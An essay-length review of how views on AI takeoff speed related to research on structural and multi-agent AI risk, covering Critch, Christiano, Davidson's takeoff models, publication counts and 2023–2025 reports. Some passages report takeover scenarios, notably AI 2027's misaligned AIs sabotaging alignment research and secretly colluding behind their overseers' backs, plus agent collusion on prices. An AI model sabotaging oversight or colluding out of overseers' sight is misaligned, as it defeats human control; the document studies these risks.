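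The commenter who had agreed with Christiano suggested that solving the single/single problem, aligning one AI with one user, might be enough, because people could then ask that AI to design AIs that cooperate well. The commenter thought more research was needed to find out. One difficulty, going by Critch's account of the boards, is that companies might come under pressure to give up oversight before the cooperative AIs were ready.

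Critch also argued for changing priorities because he expected trillion-dollar technology companies to keep trying to make AI do what they wanted, which was in their commercial interest. He thought an additional researcher could therefore do more good by studying how AI-enabled companies and countries might bargain with and govern one another. He said he would change his mind if the technology companies stopped working on alignment.

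Paul Christiano, who had published "Takeoff speeds" three years earlier, doubted that Critch's story called for anything beyond alignment and well-made treaties. Critch wanted more multipolar research whether takeoff was slow or fast. Accepting a slow takeoff evidently didn't settle whether multipolar work deserved priority.

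## Other causes in the same years, and counts of publications

While opinion on takeoff was shifting, new funders and people from political science also entered AI safety research, and AI systems became more capable. Research on risks involving many actors could have grown for those reasons even without the essays on takeoff.

### Political scientists and their funders

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which produced much of the early structural work, existed more than a year before the essays. GovAI says it was founded at Yale University in 2016, with Allan Dafoe as director. The Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) instead traces it to a centre for AI strategy that Bostrom ran from 2015.

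Dafoe came to AI from the study of war. According to 80,000 Hours, he had worked on why war has declined, how reputation and honour drive war, and what motivates provocation when crises escalate. In 2021 he was still publishing on states' reputations for resolve, so his work on AI seems to apply the same questions to a new case.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016*, Bostrom finished a paper in April 2016 on openness in AI development that covered race dynamics and both singleton and multipolar scenarios. In December he, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn released a working paper on policy for the development of superintelligence. So the founders of AI governance research began studying races and coordination while they were still writing about superintelligence.

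The funding also came at least six months before the takeoff essays. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records a gift of $1,536,222 in May 2017 for a fellowship, research and meetings. That July, Open Philanthropy recommended another $299,320 for Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI, enough to hire two full-time assistants and pay for his work in Oxford. Together the gifts came to more than $1.8 million.

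The reasons on record for funding governance research do not include an expectation of gradual progress, although funders could have formed one before 2018, since Christiano and AI Impacts had been writing about the subject since 2014. The Future of Life Institute's *Governance of AI Programme*, a $276,000 grant to Dafoe, rests on the argument that AGI may arrive this century, that making it safe will require institutions that don't yet exist, and that academics had hardly studied them. This argument applies to both fast and slow takeoff. Researchers hired in 2017 would tend to publish in 2018 and 2019, so the hiring alone would be expected to increase the number of governance papers in those years.

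### Cooperation and conflict between AIs

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI", which GovAI lists among its major reports of 2020, brought this group together with technical researchers. Dafoe wrote it with Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach and others at DeepMind. It concerns people and AIs that have different goals and information but could all gain by cooperating. For example, self-driving cars might commit in advance to a way of merging lanes.

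The tools for such work were improving for unrelated reasons. In November 2020 Critch wrote that multi-agent reinforcement learning had been somewhat neglected five years earlier but "has picked up a lot". He expected it to keep growing because interacting agents provide useful training for one another. For instance, an agent that plays against copies of itself meets harder opponents as it improves. Companies would want this kind of training whether or not they cared about safety.

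Progress in multi-agent learning could explain why the collaboration happened in 2020 and why DeepMind took part, but not why Dafoe wanted to collaborate. His views on takeoff may have contributed, since that September he had described an ecology of interacting systems as one useful way to think about AI.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studied similar problems for a different reason. Its main concern is s-risks, futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. Jesse Clifton's research agenda for the group, published around the start of 2020, is about powerful AI systems that fail to bargain peacefully. The group's *Publications* page has separate headings for cooperation and conflict and for multi-agent systems.

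Threats link conflict to suffering. If one side threatens something the other would hate, the other refuses, and the threat is carried out, the result can be worse than anything either side wanted. A group that cares most about the worst outcomes can therefore study conflict between AIs even if it doesn't think such conflict is likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world with several powerful AIs would contain 100 units of suffering on average and a world with one would contain 5. If the first has a 10% chance and the second 90%, the first accounts for 10 of the 14.5 expected units, or about 69%.

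Raising that chance from 10% to 50% would make the expected suffering from the multipolar world five times larger. A change of view on takeoff could therefore have strengthened the group's commitment to a subject it already had reason to study. The group also had a link to the takeoff debate. Its publications include a November 2020 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was arguing about soft takeoff and decisive strategic advantage around the same time.

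### Competition and deep learning

Competition was also becoming more visible. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI started at the end of 2015 as a second laboratory openly aiming at AGI. In July 2017, the month of the first draft of Dafoe's governance agenda, China's government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. By May 2018, Everitt and colleagues were reporting growing talk of an arms race.

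Such visible competition could have both weakened belief in a single winner and drawn people to study races. It can't have started research on races, because Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled an AI race in 2013, before Google bought DeepMind. But it may have made the subject easier to fund and to explain to outsiders.

Progress in deep learning is a broader possible cause of both the structural risk research and the shift to continuous takeoff views. If AI improves steadily as developers add data and computing power, a sudden jump looks less likely. If the resulting systems are useful, companies deploy many of them, and how they interact becomes a practical question.

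The best first-hand evidence for this is an aside in Critch's November 2020 post. In 2011, after thinking for some months about a talk by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, Critch decided that deep learning would probably take off and would create a need for a lot of alignment work. That worry led him to co-found the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. By 2020 he had a similar worry about alignment, which he expected to succeed commercially and create a need for work on "AI civility" that many alignment researchers thought redundant or premature. He recalled that AI researchers had once said the same about alignment.

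In Critch's account, progress in AI made alignment urgent, and progress in alignment then made relations among many systems urgent. Takeoff speed plays no part in this argument, but Critch relied on a forecast about the number of actors. As in ARCHES, he expected developers to face pressure to sell powerful, controllable AI instead of hoarding it. He admitted he could be wrong and welcomed research on the alternative, but said "that's just not where most of my chips lie".

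Critch's expectation that many actors would have powerful AI did shape his choice of topic, which partly supports the takeoff explanation. But he derived that expectation from the incentive to sell, as Christiano had in 2014, and didn't mention gradual progress. The essays could still have had some influence, since Critch said he formed these views mostly during the two years he spent on ARCHES, which would have begun around 2018. That year he considered writing about an "algorithmic social contract", a set of principles that algorithms should obey, but then found that the researcher Iyad Rahwan had already made the case.

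Deep learning also led to a lot of research on single systems. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. Researchers first developed the method for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to improve it. Deep learning could therefore have increased the amount of structural research while leaving its share of the field unchanged or smaller.

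If people who worked on deep learning but still expected a sudden jump took up many-actor problems as often as their colleagues did, deep learning would be a better explanation than takeoff views. The surveys of safety researchers from this period don't provide that comparison.

### Critch's scores for ten research areas

Critch's post is also one of the few attempts to estimate how neglect changed between 2015 and 2020. He gave each of ten areas a score out of ten, calling the numbers "entirely subjective". The second column below shows the simplest arrangement of people and AI systems to which he thought each area applied.

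| Research area | People and AIs | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | No people, one AI | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations, the theory of agents and their decisions | No people, one AI | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | No people, several AIs | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
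| Preference learning | One person, one AI | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Minimising side effects | One person, one AI | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | One person, one AI | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability, or making AI decisions understandable | One person, one AI | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Several people, one AI | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice, or algorithms for group decisions | Several people, one AI | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
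| Accountability | Several people, several AIs | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch's neglect scores fell between 2015 and 2020 by an average of 1.8 points across the six areas that involve at most one person and one AI, and by 2.0 across the four that involve several people or several AIs. In his judgement, then, attention grew about equally in both groups, as one would expect if the whole field was growing. The averages don't support the conclusion that single-system work pulled ahead, although some individual areas differed widely. Neglect of preference learning fell from 5 to 1, while neglect of multi-agent reinforcement learning fell only from 5 to 4.

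These scores are the impressions of one expert, Critch, who was arguing for areas he considered undervalued. They also cover AI research in general, most of which has little to do with catastrophe. Critch noted that most work on fairness ignored existential safety. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines. Even work on cooperation could help machines collude at people's expense. Multi-agent learning could therefore grow rapidly with very little new research on the risks.

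### What the publication counts contain

No published count gives usable yearly figures for structural or multi-agent safety work. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel released in 2020, covers safety research from the relevant years on transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) used software to group a larger collection by topic.

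Most newer mappings of AI safety research begin too late to cover all of 2018–2021. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* classifies three companies' publications by title. In the 2026 post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former trader who writes as Corm describes having Claude, Anthropic's AI model, summarise and tag papers.

| Source | Period | Total | Categories | Treatment of multi-agent work |
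|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | 2016–2020 | About 360 papers with near-complete coverage | Technical or "meta" | No separate code |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Up to 2022 | 3,201 articles | Five clusters found by software | No separate cluster |
| Delaney and colleagues | January 2022–July 2024 | 80 papers | Eleven approaches to safety | Its own category, with no papers |
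| *How much of AI labs' research is safety* | From 2016, 2021 or 2023 to 2025, depending on the company | 378 publications | Safety, capabilities or other | No separate code |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | 2020–2026 | Nearly 4,000 papers | Topic tags | No totals by topic or year |

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is larger still. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, of which 1,178 are on safety and reliability. Its data start in January 2020, so they can't show what changed after 2018.

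Riedel and Deibel's two categories are too broad to answer the question. "Technical" includes both ARCHES and work on correcting a single AI. "Meta" covers forecasting, governance and strategy, so an argument for fast takeoff and a study of arms races would count as the same kind of research. The part of the database with near-complete coverage also excludes web publications, so it would miss Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article and Christiano's *What failure looks like*.

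The publication totals are hard to interpret. Technical papers from the 17 safety organisations in Riedel and Deibel's database fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, while "meta" papers didn't fall. The count of technical papers from all organisations fell only from 92 to 82, and it rose from 125 to 161 when web content was included. Riedel and Deibel considered the pandemic, missing papers and a move to blogging as possible causes of the drop, but found none of them convincing. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

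A gap in the technical papers could easily look like growth in governance. If there had been a hypothetical 30 governance papers in each year, their share of the safety organisations' output would have risen from 29% to 38%. Secrecy could have a similar effect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, had stopped publishing most of its research by default, so the group most closely associated with fast takeoff was disappearing from the publication record while its researchers were still working.

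The counts also depend on which papers Riedel and Deibel included. They excluded work that someone would probably have written without any concern about transformative AI, which rules out most multi-agent learning. One researcher complained that they had included a robustness paper with DeepMind co-authors but missed a more widely cited one by the same first author that had no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel and Deibel agreed that their method favoured safety organisations, because they found papers mainly by asking those organisations and checking review articles.

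Kirchner and colleagues provide better evidence that the field as a whole was growing. They counted fewer than 20 articles a year in 2017 and more than 400 by 2022 on a preprint server and the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion. If structural work had stayed at 5% of that output, it would have grown from about one article a year to about twenty, and anyone following the subject would have noticed the increase. Part of the growth is an artefact, because the Alignment Forum only opened in 2018.

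Their software represented each title and abstract as a list of numbers, placed similar texts near one another and divided them into five groups. Kirchner and colleagues then named the groups by looking at the authors and common words:

| Cluster | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% |
| Value alignment | 670 | 21% |
| Tool alignment, for systems such as language models | 593 | 19% |
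| Agent alignment, for systems that act in an environment | 567 | 18% |
| AI governance | 383 | 12% |

The governance cluster is a poor measure of structural research. Its most prolific author was Kokotajlo, with 21 articles, followed by Dafoe with 19, so some of its growth could come from the takeoff debate. The software might also have put technical papers on interacting agents in any of the other clusters. Kirchner and colleagues charted each cluster's share over time but didn't report the yearly figures.

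They too found a sharp drop in preprints after 2019. They suspected that their collection had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to find more. Given one alignment paper and one other AI paper, it ranked the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Once they added the papers it found, preprints rose as fast as forum posts. This makes it more likely that some of the drop in Riedel and Deibel's data came from missing papers, though it doesn't explain why only technical work fell.

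Publication counts based on the annual reviews of alignment research for donors depend heavily on how papers were labeled. The 2019 and 2020 editions had no tag for game theory or multi-agent work, and the 2021 edition introduced one for game theory. A count by tag would therefore show no work on the subject before 2021. It would also miss ARCHES, which the reviewer tagged as an overview; Critch's post on multipolar failure, tagged under scenarios; and "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", tagged under strategy. The reviewer chose the tags informally and covered only a selection of the largest groups' papers.

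Only one of the counts has a suitable category, multi-agent safety, and no papers were assigned to it. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and assigned each to the single approach that fitted best. Thirty-one were about improving human feedback and 19 about understanding the inner workings of models. DeepMind did publish on multi-agent interactions in general, but Delaney and colleagues found no paper specifically about making them safe.

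Four years or more after the takeoff essays, the leading companies' published safety research included almost nothing on multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect commercial incentives to do much to change this. The result is little evidence about governance groups, universities or non-profits, and a paper that was partly about several agents could have been counted in another category. Without a matching count from before 2018, the result also can't show whether the companies' interest had risen, fallen or never existed.

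### What a better count would need

A useful count would begin well before 2018, perhaps in 2010, and apply the same rules to every year. It would include papers, policy articles and forum posts but report each type separately, because a forum post is usually a smaller piece of work than a paper. Kirchner and colleagues' shared dataset of forum posts, reports and preprints would be a reasonable start, though coders would have to add policy work from outside the alignment community.

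Riedel and Deibel dated each preprint by the year it first appeared, then switched to the publication year once a journal accepted it. Under that rule, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2013 race model moves to 2016, and a decision theory paper available since at least 2017 moves to 2020. Shifts of three years would make a comparison of the years around 2018 unreliable, so a better count would always use the date of first public release.

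Coders would also need separate labels for races before takeoff, war between states, and long-term relations among many AIs, since the takeoff explanation mainly predicts growth in the last. A paper could have several labels, and two people could code each paper independently to show how often they disagree. Recording whether the authors assume gradual progress, and what they worked on previously, would help to separate people who changed topic from newcomers who continued with their earlier topic.

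Detecting a change would take a fairly large sample. If structural work doubled from 5% to 10% of the field, a sample of 100 papers from each period would contain 5 structural papers before and 10 after. A difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly a fifth of the time even if the share had not changed. With 400 papers from each period, the counts would be 20 and 40, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Riedel and Deibel's near-complete set averages only about 72 papers a year, so even a perfect recoding of it might miss a doubling.

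## Takeoff expectations and structural risk work from 2022 to 2026

If expecting a fast takeoff discourages structural work, there should be less of that work when the expectation returns. It partly returned from 2023, when several of the field's best-known forecasts predicted that AI would go from economically useful to superhuman within a few years, or even months. But these forecasts mostly didn't revive the older idea that a small team would overtake the world with one big discovery, so the later period tests only part of the takeoff explanation.

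The surveys of safety researchers contain no comparable figures for views on takeoff after 2020, so the evidence of a shift again comes mostly from what prominent people published.

### Three years from a fifth of tasks to all of them

In his 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to calculate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The answer depends on how far apart those two points are and how quickly developers cross the gap. He measured the gap in "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. For the largest training run,

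effective compute = quality of software × computing power per dollar × dollars spent.

Davidson's best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the less capable one, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. If human investment multiplied effective compute by about three each year, a 10,000-fold increase would take eight years. He then made the calculation more realistic in stages.

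| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| Adding the help AI gives to research and economic growth | 5 years |
| Median when the uncertain inputs vary | 3 years |

The last step shortens takeoff for two reasons. If AGI is fairly easy to train, the gap before it can't be very large. AI may also automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy.

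Davidson adjusted the results for factors the model left out. Assuming full automation arrives this century, he gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than about four months and a 20% chance to one of more than ten years. He gave only about a 6% chance to a substantial jump in AI progress around the human range. So he largely agreed with Christiano about continuity but considered a takeoff of under a year a serious possibility. Kokotajlo, who thought AGI would take far less computing power to train, ran the model with his own figures and got runaway acceleration in mid-2028.

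### Software that improves software

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (March 2025) asked what would happen if AI could do all the work of AI research but the number of computer chips stayed fixed. Better AI would do more research and find further improvements, but these would get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates.

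That August, Davidson and Houlden (2025) quantified this in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their best data came from computer vision, where *r* was about 1.4. After several adjustments, their median estimate was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They also assumed that replacing every human researcher with many fast AI systems would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

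In their model, before software nears its limits, each doubling takes

2 to the power of *p* × (1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Here *p* measures how much extra researchers working in parallel speed things up, and its median is 0.3. With the median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so the acceleration is gentle. Most of the speed comes from the initial boost. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of recent AI progress, so an eightfold boost would produce about four years of ordinary progress in a year, even without new chips.

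Overall, they gave a probability of about 60% to at least three years of progress in one year, and about 20% to at least ten years. They warned against trusting the exact figures. Eth and Davidson point out that the argument doesn't require a discontinuous jump.

This feedback loop makes a single leader easier to imagine, because a company could run it on its own computers without waiting for the wider economy to grow. Suppose a company automates its research six months before its closest rival and then makes four years of ordinary progress per year. When the rival automates too, the leader is two years of ordinary progress ahead, although the gap in time is still six months. This is Kokotajlo's example of the two accelerating cars, with much faster acceleration.

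### The race in AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned a forecast of this kind into a detailed story. An American company called OpenBrain nearly automates coding in early 2027. Superintelligence arrives about a year after coding is fully automated, because each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained the story at length in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk.

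In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain never gets far enough ahead to ignore its rivals, because China steals its model and stays only a few months behind. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging alignment research, a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to slow down and risk losing the lead. In the ending its authors thought more likely, the committee decides not to slow down. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, later make a secret deal without the knowledge of the people who think they are in charge, and humanity dies in 2030.

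Lifland said the team spent some time trying to write a happier ending that didn't depend on solving alignment during a pause of two or three months, but couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that made a longer pause seem realistic. The best-known fast-takeoff story of the period therefore depends heavily on a structural problem in which each side keeps going partly because the other would. This supports the earlier point that believing in fast takeoff can be a reason to study races.

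Davidson and Houlden's own model gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median one in *AI 2027*. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander described a more sceptical position, in which shortages of computing power slow the improvement of AI, while regulations and the time it takes to build factories slow its effect on the economy. On this view, these delays together could stretch takeoff over decades.

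### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main sceptical alternative, "AI as Normal Technology", in the same month as *AI 2027*. They compared AI to electricity. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later reply to misunderstandings, they explained that they expected AI to affect society slowly even if its abilities kept advancing rapidly. Before a new ability changes society, someone has to build a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

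Narayanan and Kapoor rejected fast takeoff and doubted that AI improving its own design would lead to superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. If risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, governments and companies have many chances to intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted institutions that could cope with surprises, including harms spread across society, which is at least close to work on structural risk.

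They wrote that the superintelligence worldview "currently dominates the discourse". They opposed that worldview and may have exaggerated its influence, but the remark fits the impression that fast-takeoff forecasts had become prominent again. It doesn't show what most safety researchers believed. In the same year, Steven Byrnes reported that nearly all alignment researchers had rejected the old single-system scenario.

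### Conflicting measurements in 2026

By late 2026 there was some evidence about whether AI was speeding up its own development. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speedup to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup.

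METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check.

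Google DeepMind had reported in October that its progress showed no significant speed-up. The two companies may be progressing at different rates, or they may be measuring progress differently. Either way, a doubled pace isn't a discontinuity in the AI Impacts sense, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of at least ten years, and a company that makes two years of progress in one year is one year ahead of its old trend. If Anthropic alone kept up the doubled pace, its lead over an otherwise equal rival would grow by a year of ordinary progress every year. Neither company's figures show whether that is happening.

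These measurements also came too late to influence the structural work of 2023 to 2025. Researchers in those years could draw on forecasts and the AI systems already available to them.

### The structural agenda in 2023

By January 2023, the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals had included Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article on structural risk in its reading list. In the discussion of Krueger (2023), *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader recalled learning the term from that article. Another asked where the term came from, so it wasn't yet common knowledge.

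David Krueger, the co-author of ARCHES, thought the word "accident" made it sound as if nobody could have foreseen a disaster, when developers might have strong incentives to take an obvious risk. Steven Byrnes asked whether it would help to define an accident more plainly, as any disaster that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI's code didn't want. Krueger replied that this definition still assumed there was such a thing as "the AGI code", which left out many possible risks. Rohin Shah was less keen on the term "structural", because it can sound as if no particular person or organisation did anything wrong.

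A few months later, Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023) classified large-scale risks from AI by who was responsible for them. They wrote that most papers on societal-scale and existential risk had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system. They were writing five years after the takeoff essays, and one of them had been calling for other work since at least 2020. They did not count the papers, but their impression matches the review by Delaney and colleagues, who found no multi-agent safety papers from the leading companies.

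Their taxonomy has six types of risk. Five depend on what a technology's creators intended and whether it served those intentions. The remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", covers harm from processes for which nobody in particular is responsible. In one of their stories, free software predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of whom then become unemployed and steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same software to choose suspects, and each arrest makes it more likely to predict that similar people will be arrested. The predictions help cause the arrests they forecast, although no single employer or police force creates the cycle.

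Critch and Russell also retold Critch's Production Web, a story about automated companies that come to trade mainly with one another. They compared such an industry to algae, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect. They didn't argue for any view of takeoff, but in their version machines become able to do almost any job within a few years, and the world then changes so gradually that people can't agree when to stop.

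### How people could lose influence gradually

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, made the fullest case for a slow catastrophe. It argued that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a coordinated attempt by AIs to seize power. Krueger was one of its six authors.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people at all. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people to function, which gives those in charge a reason to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI could remove it by doing people's work more cheaply.

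About 60% of US output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of demand, so workers' wages influence what companies produce. In a hypothetical economy with an output of 100, workers earn 60. If AI raises output to 1,000 and labour's share falls to 12%, workers earn 120, twice as much, but have far less influence over what companies produce. If labour's share falls to 3%, they earn 30, and AI-run businesses may also bid up the price of land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues call the first outcome relative disempowerment and the second absolute disempowerment. Capital income or welfare payments could replace some of the lost income.

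Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them. A belief that badly harmed its followers tended to die out when their community failed. If AIs write, recommend and eventually consume much of what circulates, an idea could spread without helping any human community survive. People gradually learned to recognise spam and social-media propaganda, but culture could start to change too fast for them to learn to recognise new forms of manipulation.

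States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government that treats its population badly enough risks a revolt, or soldiers who refuse to fire on the public. Automated police and armies would remove that check, and taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. "Gradual Disempowerment" compares such states to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens.

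Each system can weaken the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers have money to lobby governments and influence public opinion. Even a sensible remedy can shift the problem to another system. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes but leaves citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

### Would people let it happen?

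Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that technology has usually made people better off. They answer that earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people needed for others, whereas AI could eventually do nearly all cognitive work. That difference is a good reason not to rely on the historical pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern will reverse. The comparison with rentier states is also only suggestive. Norway has large oil revenues and a strong democracy, although it also taxes its citizens heavily.

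*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition would make the process hard to stop even if people noticed it. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that doesn't, and the temptation to evade the rules grows with the value of the restricted uses. The paper suggests measuring AI's share of the economy and of major decisions, requiring human oversight, and using tax revenue to support human participation. It says that limits on AI would mostly buy time, and that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

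Christiano's response to the Production Web also applies here. If people had AIs that reliably served them, those AIs could explain what was happening and help negotiate a way out. Kulveit and colleagues include such AI delegates among possible remedies but argue that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because an AI can do exactly what its owner asks while the owner's incentives change. This largely extends Christiano and Critch's 2021 disagreement from companies to culture and the state.

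Expectations about takeoff also affect how much the argument matters. If one misaligned AI took over within months of automating research, taxes and elections would have little time to erode. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to respond at many points. The danger seems greatest between those cases, with AI good enough to replace people widely but no single system in control. Critch has described a fairly quick version. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put 50% on humanity gradually ceding control to AGI after its invention in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

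Of these texts, *Gradual Disempowerment* comes closest to what the takeoff explanation predicts, because incremental progress is part of its argument. But it claims that incremental progress would be enough for catastrophe, which someone who expects a fast takeoff could also accept. Its sources are mostly older structural writing: Bostrom's 2002 discussion of competition eroding values, Dafoe's 2015 work on how economic and military rivalry shapes technology, Alexander's "Ascended economy?", Hanson's *The Age of Em*, Christiano's *What failure looks like* and ARCHES. It cites neither of the 2018 takeoff essays.

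### Agents, and a century of progress in a few years

In February 2025 Lewis Hammond and several dozen co-authors published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" for the Cooperative AI Foundation. They started from the expectation that companies would soon deploy huge numbers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and that these would constantly deal with one another. They described three ways this could go wrong:

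- Agents that want the same thing fail to coordinate.
- Agents with different goals end up in a harmful conflict.
- Agents cooperate when people would rather they didn't, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

The report also covers what makes such failures more likely, including private information, the inability to make credible commitments, and selection for agents that compete well. A group of agents can have abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. The analysis doesn't require a view about takeoff, although faster progress would leave less time to test the agents. Several of the report's authors had worked on these problems for years. Jesse Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda on bargaining between AIs, Edward Hughes co-wrote "Open Problems in Cooperative AI", and Jan Kulveit had just published "Gradual Disempowerment".

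By contrast, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (March 2025) that AI able to do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. They concluded that alignment was only one of many problems people should prepare for. New weapons might spread, a small group might use AI to seize power, countries might race to claim resources in space, and societies would have to decide how to treat digital minds.

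MacAskill and Moorhouse saw fast progress as a reason to do more work on institutions and competing actors now. One could object that people should concentrate on aligning advanced AI and leave other problems until later, because AI will be better than people at solving them. MacAskill and Moorhouse replied that some problems will arrive before AI can solve them, and that some solutions only work if people agree on them early. For example, it is easier to settle how to divide resources in space before anyone knows who will be able to take them.

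### Growth in both lines of work

The texts make different assumptions about takeoff, and they don't divide neatly into fast-takeoff work on single systems and slow-takeoff work on many.

| Text | Speed | Need for a sudden jump | Powerful actors | Many-actor problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | No general claim; a few years in the main story | None | Many automated companies | Harm for which nobody is responsible |
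| Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025 | Gradual | None | Companies, states and AIs | People losing influence over society |
| "Multi-Agent Risks", February 2025 | No claim needed | None | Many deployed agents | Failed coordination, conflict and collusion |
| "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion", March 2025 | Very fast | None | Left open; one group seizing power is a risk | Weapons, concentration of power and claims on resources |
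| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | None | The US and China, a few months apart | A race that discourages caution |
| "AI as Normal Technology", April 2025 | Slow effects on society | Rejects fast takeoff | Many developers and users | Institutions adapting to widespread use |

Prominent fast-takeoff forecasts and structural work appeared together, several of them within about three months in early 2025. This counts against the simplest version of the takeoff explanation, in which people who expect rapid progress lose interest in many-actor problems. Two of the fast scenarios presented those problems as urgent. But researchers had mainly returned to expecting speed, and someone who expects a fast takeoff with China a few months behind still has several actors to think about. If researchers had returned to expecting one project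 to leave every rival behind, structural work might have suffered, and the record of these years can't rule that out.

Researchers' views on takeoff may have influenced which structural problems they studied. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about people gradually losing influence during a long transition, while Kokotajlo and colleagues concentrated on a race lasting months. MacAskill and Moorhouse looked for agreements that people would need to reach before takeoff. The link is plausible, since gradual loss of influence takes time and people need a valuable prize to race for, but the evidence is a handful of well-known texts, and less famous papers might not fit the pattern.

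The growth of the field makes the comparison harder, because the number of structural articles can rise while their share falls. Kirchner and colleagues' data include roughly 400 alignment articles a year. If that total had doubled to 800 by 2025 while the structural share fell from 5% to 3%, the number of structural articles would still have risen from 20 to 24. The appearance of several major reports therefore doesn't show whether the share rose or fell.

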